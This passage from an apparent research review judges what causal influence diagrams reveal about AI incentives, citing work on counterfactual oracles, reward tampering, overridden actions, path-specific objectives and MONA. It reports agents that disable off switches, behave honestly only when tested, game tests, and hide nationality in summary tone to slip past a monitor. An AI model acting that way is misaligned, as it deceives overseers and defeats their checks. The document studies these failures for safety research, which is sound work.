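A second commenter on the forum post objected to a verdict about oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. If an oracle's reward depends on whether its prediction comes true, and investors trust it, predicting that a company will go bankrupt could cause the bankruptcy and earn the reward. The diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on that state.

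Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, nobody reads the oracle's answer, and an automated system waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets zero reward whatever happens. The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so its best answer is a forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it.

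They tested this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would make 6 if nobody read the forecast, an oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts does best to forecast 10.5, because publishing that forecast makes the profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. A counterfactual oracle does best to forecast 6, although publishing that forecast would make the profit 7.8. In the experiment, the network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero but its error on published ones did not, as expected from the design.

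Everitt and colleagues drew the proposal with two copies of the world, the actual one and a counterfactual one in which nobody reads the answer. Only the counterfactual copy has an arrow to the reward. No path runs from the answer through the actual world to the reward, so they concluded that the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies vanishes.

The commenter liked the diagrams but didn't agree that the design fixed the incentive, because it contained black boxes. Why couldn't the oracle manipulate the automated grader? And why should anyone think that the grader measures the right quantity? The commenter worried that clever engineering of this kind produces safety measures that we don't see how to break, which is different from measures that don't break. Everitt conceded that the argument was valid only under the assumptions the commenter had named. (He also agreed to weaken a separate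 claim, that trained systems act as if they were optimising their training reward.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote that their argument holds as long as the automated validation system "is not vulnerable to manipulation". This is their main assumption, and the later diagram does not show it.

In an online discussion, *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles*, a critic argued that the design leaves the problem of manipulation unsolved because it assumes a machine that is immune to it. The critic said a powerful oracle's best strategy might be to alter the machine that tracks the share price so that its reading always matches the oracle's answer, and people couldn't check for this because the design forbids them to look. A defender replied that the grader could be very simple, and that if it only measures the distance between the answer and a recorded number, there may be nothing to manipulate.

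A diagram can represent both sides of that exchange. We add a node for the state of the grading machine, with an arrow from the answer and an arrow to the reward. This path from the answer to the reward means the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the grader's state. The defender's proposal deletes the arrow from the answer to the grader's state. The diagram has turned a vague worry about black boxes into a dispute about whether that arrow belongs in the graph, which is the kind of clarity that defenders of CIDs promise.

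But nobody would have learned from the original diagram that the node was missing, because the diagram was correct by the rules for CIDs. The reward depends on the answer, so there is an arrow from the answer to the reward, and that arrow covers every route the analyst hasn't drawn separately, including manipulating the grader.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe another variable missing from the diagram. If an answer goes unread, people may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, which would defeat the purpose of hiding the first answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), answers instead go unread only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning, so the argument for safety depends on what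 that world contains.

### Which assumptions a reader can find

The published cases suggest where a reader should expect to find each kind of assumption:

| Assumption | Can a reader find it in the diagram? |
|---|---|
| The recommender can't observe opinions directly | Yes, from the missing information link |
| Debaters get their reward from the user's judgement | Yes, from the arrow into the utility nodes |
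| In CIRL, the reward doesn't depend on feedback | Yes, from the missing path |
| How strongly opinions affect clicks | No, this is part of a function |
| Whether developers trained the click predictor on single posts or whole sessions | No, unless the analyst adds mechanism variables |
| Whether an oracle can manipulate its grader | No, unless the analyst adds a node for the grader |

Some of the assumptions in the upper half of the table are easy to get right because the designers decide them. A company knows its recommender's inputs and measure of success, and can draw those arrows from the source code. Arrows that describe people, such as the one from posts to opinions, need evidence from outside the company. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2019 that the rough structure is often known or can be guessed with confidence, and that when it isn't, the analysis is simple enough to repeat for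 several possible structures. Repeating it shows whether a doubtful arrow changes the verdict, but doesn't help with the grader, because analysts can only try out nodes they have thought of.

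## Do the diagrams help to compare training setups?

CIDs have helped researchers compare safety designs that already existed, and at least one training method starts from a diagram. But in the studies below, the diagrams rarely predicted anything the researchers had not already worked out from the training objective.

Defenders argue that each way of training a system has its own diagram, so an analyst can compare the diagrams and see which setups create a problematic incentive. This would help most if a diagram led to a new prediction that training then confirmed. It would help less if the diagram unified designs from separate papers, by showing that they remove the same path and need the same assumptions. It would help least if the diagram merely illustrated a conclusion that somebody had reached in another way.

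### Reward tampering

A reinforcement learning system gets its reward from a program, the reward function, and a capable system might raise its reward by interfering with that program instead of doing its task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses CIDs to compare designs meant to prevent this.

In the running example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function initially rewards rocks instead. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the function itself, one by flipping the sign of the reward for rocks and the other by flipping the sign for diamonds.

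An ordinary agent does best by making both rocks and diamonds pay and then gathering everything. In the diagram, its action affects later rewards along two routes:

- action → later state → later reward
- action → later reward function → later reward

The designers want the agent to use only the route through the state.

One remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now, even for future steps. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation. It removes the arrow from the later reward function to the reward the agent maximises. But the agent's later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then, which leaves the longer path action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward.

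An agent that takes this into account when it plans has an incentive to keep its reward function unchanged. On the grid, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. The path in the diagram disappears if the agent plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later actions. Such an agent has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds after the correction.

The drawback of planning this way is inconsistent behaviour over time. The agent might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, after a correction, push them out again. It also has no incentive to learn what the user wants, so if the user's square were in a far corner of the grid, the agent would have no reason to go there.

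Another remedy, uninfluenceable learning, bases the reward on something the agent can't change. In direct learning, which includes CIRL, this is the reward function the user intends, which the agent can't see and has to infer from the user's feedback. In the counterfactual version, it is the reward function the user would have settled on if the agent had followed some fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. In both diagrams, the feedback affects the reward only through the agent's later actions, so the agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative.

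The table compares four of these agents. Its last column is for an invented grid with one rock and one diamond.

| Agent | Path through the reward function or feedback | Best behaviour on the grid | Diamonds minus rocks in the goal area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Straight to the reward | Makes both pay and gathers both | 0 |
| Current-RF, allows for later changes | Through its later actions | Avoids the user and gathers the rock | −1 |
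| Current-RF, ignores later changes | None | Accepts the correction and gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Direct learning | Through its later actions, as information | Goes to the user and gathers the diamond | 1 |

Direct learning does well here, but it requires the agent to infer the intended reward function, which it never observes. The agent therefore can't learn from data how feedback relates to that function, so the designers have to specify the relationship. If they get it wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. A counterfactual agent may also ignore a genuine correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. An incentive to gather information can also be harmful, since an agent could pursue it by interrogating the user.

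Everitt and colleagues treat separately the case where the agent leaves the reward function unchanged but feeds it false observations. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the camera's image. Hibbard had proposed a remedy in 2012, called model-based utility functions, which compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just stuck a picture on its lens should not believe that a diamond is in front of it.

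The diagram supports only part of this argument. Observations still shape beliefs, so a path runs from the action through the camera and the belief to the reward, and the criterion can't rule out an incentive to influence what the camera records. It does rule out an incentive to tamper with the model that produces the beliefs, if the agent ignores future changes to that model when it plans. The rest of the argument depends on whether the reward function interprets the beliefs correctly, which the arrows don't show. The beliefs may also become harder to interpret as the agent learns. A 90% confidence in one of two possibilities might be stored as (0.9, 0.1) before retraining and as (0.1, 0.9) afterwards, and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour.

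None of these remedies came from a diagram. Schmidhuber proposed judging plans by the current reward function in 2007, for programs that can rewrite their own code. The idea of planning as though nothing will change comes from Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 work on safe interruption, and CIRL appeared the same year. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that most of their designs were already in the literature. They report no training runs and call empirical tests an important next step. All this supports the critic, because people found the designs by thinking directly about what the agent maximises, and analysis with diagrams later reached the same conclusions.

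But the earlier papers had often left unclear what exactly a design guaranteed, and on what conditions. Everitt and colleagues found that the verdict on current-RF agents depends on up to three missing arrows:

- The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- The reward function carries no information about how the world will change.
- The reward for a future step depends on the state of the world at that step and not on the reward function in force by then.

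They write that these conditions would be easy to miss without causal modelling, and they connect two of them to realistic failures. If other agents can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to rewrite the function to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that allows for later changes may want to make the change just to see the reaction. An agent that ignores later changes doesn't need the condition about information, which gives designers a further reason to prefer that kind of agent. The diagrams are useful here, but for unifying known designs, by making them comparable and showing what each one assumes.

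### Overridden actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) predicts what an agent learns if something changes its actions before they take effect, and tests the predictions on trained agents. For example, a supervisor might block a dangerous move, or damage might make a robot's arm unreliable. Designers usually want the agent to ignore the supervisor's overrides, because an agent that takes them into account may learn to evade them.

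Leike and colleagues had found in 2017 that an algorithm called Q-learning ignored such changes while another, Sarsa, adapted to them. They suspected this was because Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of the policy it is following, whereas Q-learning learns the value of the best policy it could follow.

Both algorithms keep an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, they update the estimate by adding the reward just received to the estimated value of a next action. Langlois and Everitt pointed out that when something overrides actions, there are two ways to define Sarsa's next action, so they compared four algorithms:

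- **Q-learning** uses the next action with the highest estimate.
- **Virtual Sarsa** uses the next action that the agent's policy selects, before any override.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses the next action that actually takes place, after any override.
- **Black-box optimisation** keeps no such estimates. It tries out whole policies and favours those that collect the most reward.

An agent could evade overrides by steering towards situations where they are rarer, for example by disabling an off switch. It could also adjust its policy to trigger fewer of them, for example by behaving well when tested. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, if they converge, find the best policy for a world without overrides, so they should do neither. Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not at the current one, so it should only steer towards situations with fewer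 overrides, while black-box optimisation should do both.

To test this, they built a small environment in which a supervisor checks the agent by simulation. The agent first chooses between a real task and a simulated one, and gets its choice 90% of the time. In the real task, it earns 2 for completing the task honestly and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the simulated task, it earns 0 and 1 respectively. Whenever the agent enters the real task, the supervisor runs the agent's policy on the simulated task. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a penalty of 3.

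| Algorithm | Predicted to steer away from overrides? | Predicted to adjust its policy to avoid triggering them? | What it learned | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Chooses the real task, cheats in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | No | Chooses the real task, cheats in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Chooses the simulated task, cheats in both | 0.6 |
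| Black-box optimisation | Yes | Yes | Chooses the real task, cheats only there | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rules of the environment. The black-box agent, for example, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7, compared with 1.8 for an agent that chooses the real task and is always honest. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the behaviour shown. The black-box agent learned to look honest when tested so that it could cheat where cheating gave the most reward. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite scoring worst, because the supervisor can see at once that something is wrong with the reward.

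In a gridworld with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while Empirical Sarsa and the black-box method learned to disable it. In another gridworld, drinking a bottle of whisky earned the agent a small reward but then replaced 90% of its actions with random ones. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, because they ignore whatever changes their actions, and the other two avoided it. So none of these algorithms behaves well in both gridworlds unless the designer can choose which changes it treats as overrides and which as part of the environment.

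These results contradict the earlier explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning. The experiments confirmed this new prediction, but it came from the algorithms' equations. Langlois and Everitt proved which problem each algorithm solves and then drew a diagram of that problem. All four agents trained in the same environment, so a single diagram of the environment could not have shown how they differ.

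The method also soon reached its limits. Empirical Sarsa's equations sometimes have no solution, so only part of its objective fits in a diagram. An extra experiment reversed the agent's preferences among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The black-box method adapted and averaged 0.55, while Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa averaged −0.46. Empirical Sarsa had no later step to steer towards, so it is unsurprising that it did no better than Q-learning. A fifth algorithm, REINFORCE, averaged −0.54 and behaved like none of the others. Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour for future work, though it belongs to the policy-gradient family, which developers also use to train language models.

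The diagrams helped to distinguish the two kinds of evasion, because each kind corresponds to a different pair of paths, but they only illustrated the predictions. Kenton and colleagues later made the correction that the diagram should not have shown the agent's policy as an ordinary variable. This supports the reading above, because the correction left the proofs and experimental results unchanged.

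### Ignoring chosen causal paths

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) makes the diagram part of the training method. The modeller picks out a "delicate" variable in the diagram, one that is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The modeller then deletes the arrows by which the agent's action reaches that variable, and trains the agent on the reward that the remaining paths would produce.

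In symbols, the agent that considers action $a$ maximises

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}},$$

which is the utility when the agent takes $a$ but the delicate variable $Z$ has the value it would have had under some default action $\bar a$. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same device to detect an incentive, and here it serves to remove one.

In one example, an agent is trying to reach a melting ice cream. If it takes the long way round, it arrives late and gets a reward of 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can get past only by pushing the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as though the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

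The agent does take the short way if the person falls in for some other reason. When each step has a 10% chance of being a random action, the agent sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then takes the short way, which raises its average reward to 1.43. The designers could simply have penalised pushing here, but the method is for cases in which nobody knows how to write the penalty.

Designers still have to estimate what the delicate variable would have been. They can simulate a trustworthy default policy, apply a rule for how the variable normally changes, or freeze it at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues show that these choices reproduce several earlier proposals. Current-RF optimisation freezes the reward function, and the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks freezes the user's preferences. Simulating a default policy produces a counterfactual reward function and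 also decoupled approval, in which a person rates a different action from the one the agent took. The closest earlier proposal is Taylor's 2016 method for maximising a quantity while ignoring effects through some channel, though it mostly concerned single decisions.

This is the best example of unification in the CID literature, because it exposed an assumption that all these proposals share. Each proposal removes the agent's reason to influence something, so each is safe only if accidental influence on that thing is unlikely to cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and say that the earlier papers had not acknowledged it. A designer who knew only one of the proposals could easily have thought that the problem was specific to that method.

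They tested the approach in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, and those who get good recommendations visit more often. They treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as something the recommender was allowed to influence. Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the delicate variable slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulation was designed so that stability fails, so the result illustrates a conclusion they had already reached in theory.

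The simulation also included an earlier method, which moves recommenders between groups of users so that none of them gains from changing its own users' tastes. Analysing this method with the framework reveals two faults. The recommenders return to the same groups after a fixed number of steps, which weakens the incentive without removing it, and the groups grow apart over time. The method slowed the drift at first but increased it by the end. However, Farquhar and colleagues attribute this outcome to a side effect. Moving the recommenders made them more accurate, and accurate recommendations change tastes faster. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the diagnosis from the diagram.

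The method is harder to use outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the effect that the objective calls for, so designers need further assumptions. They also need a causal graph, which Farquhar and colleagues concede is difficult to produce when it is unclear "how to carve up reality". The critic's objection matters more here than it did for analysis, because a wrong arrow in a path-specific objective affects the training of the system itself, rather than leading to a wrong verdict that a colleague might catch.

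### Myopic optimisation with approval

Language models entered this line of work with Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose title is short for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacking over several steps, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want, and an early action sets up a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it trains each action to maximise

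$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[\text{later rewards}],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score,

$$r(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a).$$

The approval $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be, made without seeing the results. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer considers sensible.

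The CID appears only in one short subsection, one figure and one theorem, with a proof of a few lines in an appendix. In the diagram for ordinary training, paths run from the action through all later states to all later rewards, whereas in the diagram for MONA they run only to the immediate reward and the approval. The criterion therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards under MONA. The theorem also states that the ordinary agent "has" an incentive on all of them, but the proof shows only that the agent's graph admits one.

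A reader can see most of this from the two formulas, since MONA's leaves out the later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues introduce the diagram to formalise an observation they have just made in words, and none of their experiments depends on it, so for MONA itself the diagram is an illustration. They say that Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents had a similar aim. MONA is also related to earlier CID research, which they cite in connection with decoupled approval, and they describe the recommender that earns predicted clicks as a special case of MONA.

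The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Two of the three environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. An automated grader checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't seen. With MONA, the rewards were calculated in the same way, but the reward for the code didn't influence how the model learned to write tests. Its measured reward was lower, but its code was better.

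In the other, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had set up the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. With MONA, the model did about as well as possible without information about nationality.

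To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. This greatly reduced the performance of the ordinarily trained model and made no difference to the other. It is the same kind of intervention that defines a response incentive, carried out on a language model. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone. They suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began, which one would not have guessed from the arrow from the monitor to the reward.

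The third environment was a gridworld in which a camera ends the episode once it detects a box falling into a hole. An agent can block the camera and push in a second box. The agent trained with MONA didn't do this, but agents that optimised over more steps did. This agrees with the diagram, because a longer horizon restores the paths to later rewards. But it is unreliable as a general rule. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects a total reward of 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead collects −91. An agent may also start a long reward hack by accident if the first move happens to be rewarded immediately.

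In one environment, ordinary training didn't produce the collusion the researchers expected. Two language-model agents bid in a series of auctions, where they were expected to learn to take turns winning at very low prices. They tried various ways of colluding but settled on competitive bidding, just as they did with MONA. The researchers blame the learning setup. Whatever the cause, they couldn't tell from a path that permits an incentive whether training would lead the agents to act on it.

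The most useful comparison in the paper is between two kinds of approval. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome of a decision that a frozen copy of a model made after reading the summary. The reward hacking came back, even though using outcomes seems like a sensible way to ground the approval in facts. The trained model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model's loan decisions came to depend on it.

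MONA's published diagram can't distinguish these two versions. It has a single node for approval, and the arrow into that node can represent either an overseer's opinion or a frozen model's decision. In both cases, the graph admits an incentive to influence the approval. If the analyst adds the frozen model's decision as a separate node, the path summary → decision → approval shows where the problem is. But the analyst has to suspect the problem before adding the node, as with the counterfactual oracle's grader.

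Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safe end, the overseer asks whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. At the other end, the overseer lets the agent finish and rewards it based on what happens, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They leave it to others to find out where in this range the method stops being safe.

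Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a start on this in the camera gridworld. Heath is an independent researcher who repackaged the published code and added several approval mechanisms, including classifiers that learn to predict whether an action leads to intended or hacked behaviour. For the original methods, the comparison relies on data that the MONA team had released, not on new full-length training runs:

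| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run (Heath) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent with learned approval never hacked the reward, but it usually failed at the task. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failures to insufficient training. An agent that has barely learned to push a box has probably had little chance to learn to block a camera, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also needed examples of hacked behaviour to learn from, but MONA is meant to work when the overseer can't recognise a hack.

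Exact and learned approval have the same CID because both scores depend only on the current situation and the action, so the diagram gives no reason to expect 99.9% from one and 11.9% from the other. It also leaves out how the classifiers learned, just as the recommender's diagram left out how the click predictor learned. An approval model trained on which actions had led to high rewards, without the hacks being marked, could learn to approve of blocking the camera. The diagram would still show no path from the action through later states to the approval.

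## Does a trained system follow the incentives in its diagram?

A trained system often doesn't follow the incentives in its diagram, or follows them only roughly. The incentive definitions all refer to optimal policies or the best attainable utility, so the analysis describes a system that maximises the utility node as well as possible. Training can fall short of that optimum. It can also produce a system that earns a high reward in training by pursuing some other goal, and behaves differently once circumstances change.

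A system that falls slightly short of optimal can fail to respond to a variable that has a response incentive. Suppose the grade predictor in the earlier invented example sees an applicant's group but not the school. The most accurate rule predicts "high" for group A and "low" for group B, and is right 57.5% of the time. Every optimal policy uses the group, so there is a response incentive on it. But predicting "high" for everyone is right 56.5% of the time, and a training run that ended slightly early could easily settle on that rule, which doesn't use the group.

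The same weakness applies when a diagram shows no incentive. If the model is given school and gender, the graph admits no response incentive on gender. But a model trained on a few hundred applicants might learn a chance correlation between gender and grades, and so treat men and women differently.

Studying optimal policies is enough to understand what an objective rewards. But Everitt and colleagues also wanted to use the diagrams for prediction, which works only if training produces a system that pursues that objective.

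### Does a trained agent pursue its reward?

In their 2019 comparison of safety proposals, Everitt and colleagues wrote that deployed agents appear to be optimising the reward function used in training. A commenter on the Alignment Forum objected that this usually isn't true, citing *Risks from Learned Optimization*, published that year by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. The commenter argued that the goal that best explained a trained agent's behaviour would often differ from the training reward, even if an observer identified that goal perfectly. Everitt called this a fair point, and in another discussion he wrote that he found the possibility of such a gap convincing and well worth exploring.

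In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner explained in more detail how the gap could arise. In his example, a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press adjusts the robot's network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely in similar situations. Because the robot is dealing with trash at the time, it gets better at recognising trash and more inclined to put it away.

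Later, the robot works out that the button produces the reward. A CID with reward as the utility node has a path from the robot's action through the button to the reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the button. But training has never reinforced pressing the button, so Turner saw no reason to expect the robot to press it. A robot that wanted trash put away would have a reason to avoid pressing it, because the rewards would train it to press the button instead of collecting trash.

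Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to the policy that earns the most reward. Turner thought these proofs irrelevant to real agents, which can't try every action and would soon destroy themselves if they did. He also rejected the argument that training must select for agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything correlated with reward. If the goal is always the only red object in training, an agent that heads for red objects earns as much as one that wants reward. In 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to rewards without planning with a model of the world.

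Paul Christiano disagreed. He argued that a system that understands the world well tends to earn more reward by choosing actions for the reward they will bring than by trying to complete the task, so over time training should favour the first approach. He thought incomplete exploration would lead a system to value the task instead only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, thought Turner's outcome was plausible if the reward went wrong only when the system seized control of it. But he argued that if people rate the system's outputs, it can almost always do slightly better by working out what they will rate highly, so training keeps pushing it to do that.

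Other replies disputed how widely the argument applies. Steve Byrnes would have made only the weaker claim that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The clearest case is a system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

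Whether a trained system follows an incentive in its CID depends a lot on whether it came across the opportunity in training. If agitating posts got more clicks in training, a policy-gradient method would make a recommender show them more often, even if the recommender doesn't value clicks. Turner's argument mainly casts doubt on verdicts about things the system never tried, such as taking over its reward button, and leaves the recommender's incentive to agitate users largely intact.

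Language models have since become known for gaming their tasks, such as by hard-coding the answers to a programming test, and some readers took this as evidence against Turner. He replied that finding an unintended solution isn't the same as seeking the reward signal. He pointed to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge a model towards editing its own reward function. By his count, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could reinforce reasoning about reward.

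*Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a flawed reward during training from cheating on a task given in a prompt, although the two often coincide. A CID of the training setup can show how a system might exploit a flawed reward. It is less useful for a deployed model that cheats on a user's task, because that model may no longer receive any reward, and the analyst can't assume that its goal is the training reward.

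### The same objective with different training algorithms

An incentive can also have no effect on behaviour until someone changes the training algorithm. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gave an early demonstration in systems that change the data they will later receive. A recommender does this if it drives away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

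They called an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the learner would acquire it at above-chance rates given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. They noted that Everitt and colleagues had focused on which incentives are present, and that a present incentive may never be revealed or pursued. They thought designers often hide an incentive instead of removing it. For example, a model would score better if it fitted its predictions to the test data, but designers normally keep that data away from it.

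Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner could do better by changing its future data, although its designers wanted it to consider only the current step. In one, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and tries to minimise its squared error. Predicting zero for both is best at any single step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero for both gives an average error of 2 per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first and zero for the other gives about 1.25.

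The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step, but an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agent's training objective counts only the current reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

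Learners with ordinary gradient-based training passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They left the reward unchanged, and each learner still optimised only for the current step. But with large populations, the learners often failed both tests, giving up performance now for better performance later. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between replacements.

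A CID of the intended objective has no path from the agent's move to any later reward, so the criterion rules out an incentive to influence the next step. An analyst could redraw it with the whole population-based procedure as the agent and the reward at the end of each interval as the utility. If an interval lasts several steps, earlier moves affect that reward, so the new diagram includes the missing path. But learners also cooperated when each interval lasted only one step, which the new diagram doesn't explain.

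An example with five cooperating learners suggests why. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns 0.5 at first, and the procedure replaces another learner with a copy of it. Soon both defectors earn −0.5 because of their own previous defections, while the cooperators earn 0. The procedure then starts replacing the defectors with cooperators, although it only compares rewards at a single step.

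Q-learning sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma too, with no population and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time, though only when the researchers specially chose its starting conditions. The agent usually repeats its last move, so most of its cooperative moves come right after cooperating, and many of its defections come right after defecting. Its average rewards for the two moves can therefore look about equal, even though defecting is always better at the current step. No part of this algorithm optimizes long-run reward, so the analyst can't explain the cooperation by finding the right utility node.

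The researchers also tried the remedy described in the last section, moving learners between copies of the environment. In most cases, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, but cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and one-step intervals. With Q-learning, the remedy prevented the failures completely.

They then simulated a news recommender, in a setting much like the one Farquhar and colleagues later used. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below that. Moving recommenders between groups of users didn't reduce the change. In the simulation, recommendations always influence users by design, so the experiment is evidence that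 population-based training can increase that influence, but not that real recommenders behave this way.

### When two goals fit the same training

Friedl and colleagues express the gap between the training reward and the learned goal within the CID formalism. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of conditions under which developers train a system, and let $\Pi^*_\sigma(U)$ be the set of optimal policies for utility function $U$ under condition $\sigma$. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between $U$ and another utility function $\tilde U$ if

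$$\Pi^*_\sigma(U)=\Pi^*_\sigma(\tilde U)\quad\text{for every }\sigma\in\mathcal{S}.$$

In such an environment, a system that maximises $\tilde U$ does as well in training as one that maximises $U$. The ambiguity matters if, under some other condition, every policy that is best for $\tilde U$ is very bad for $U$.

Their example is a system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer provides the training labels, all of which happen to be right. After training, the system meets code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. It may have learned to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Suppose there are 100 new pieces of code, and the engineer would wrongly approve 20 of them:

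| What the system learned to predict | Right about the code in training | Agrees with the engineer in training | Right about the new code | Agrees with the engineer on the new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code is correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| The engineer's label | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Friedl and colleagues call a system of the second type an *evaluation simulator*. In the diagram, the utility node depends on the system's answer and the engineer's evaluation, so it rewards agreement with the engineer. A system that kept maximising this utility after training would be an evaluation simulator. The developers hope for a system that stops maximising it once the engineer starts making mistakes. This reverses the usual worry, which is that a trained system won't pursue its reward.

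The paper has separate theorems for evaluators that make mistakes during training and evaluators that don't. Theorem 5.1 covers mistakes a system can learn to predict, meaning that its best guess about the truth sometimes differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Under this theorem, every robustly capable agent, one whose policy is optimal under all the relevant conditions, is then a dishonest evaluation simulator. For example, if the engineer always rejects correct code that has no comments, the best-scoring answer for such code is "incorrect", even if the system believes the code is correct. If the engineer instead mislabels a random tenth of the code, the true label is still the best guess about the engineer's verdict, because the two match 90% of the time.

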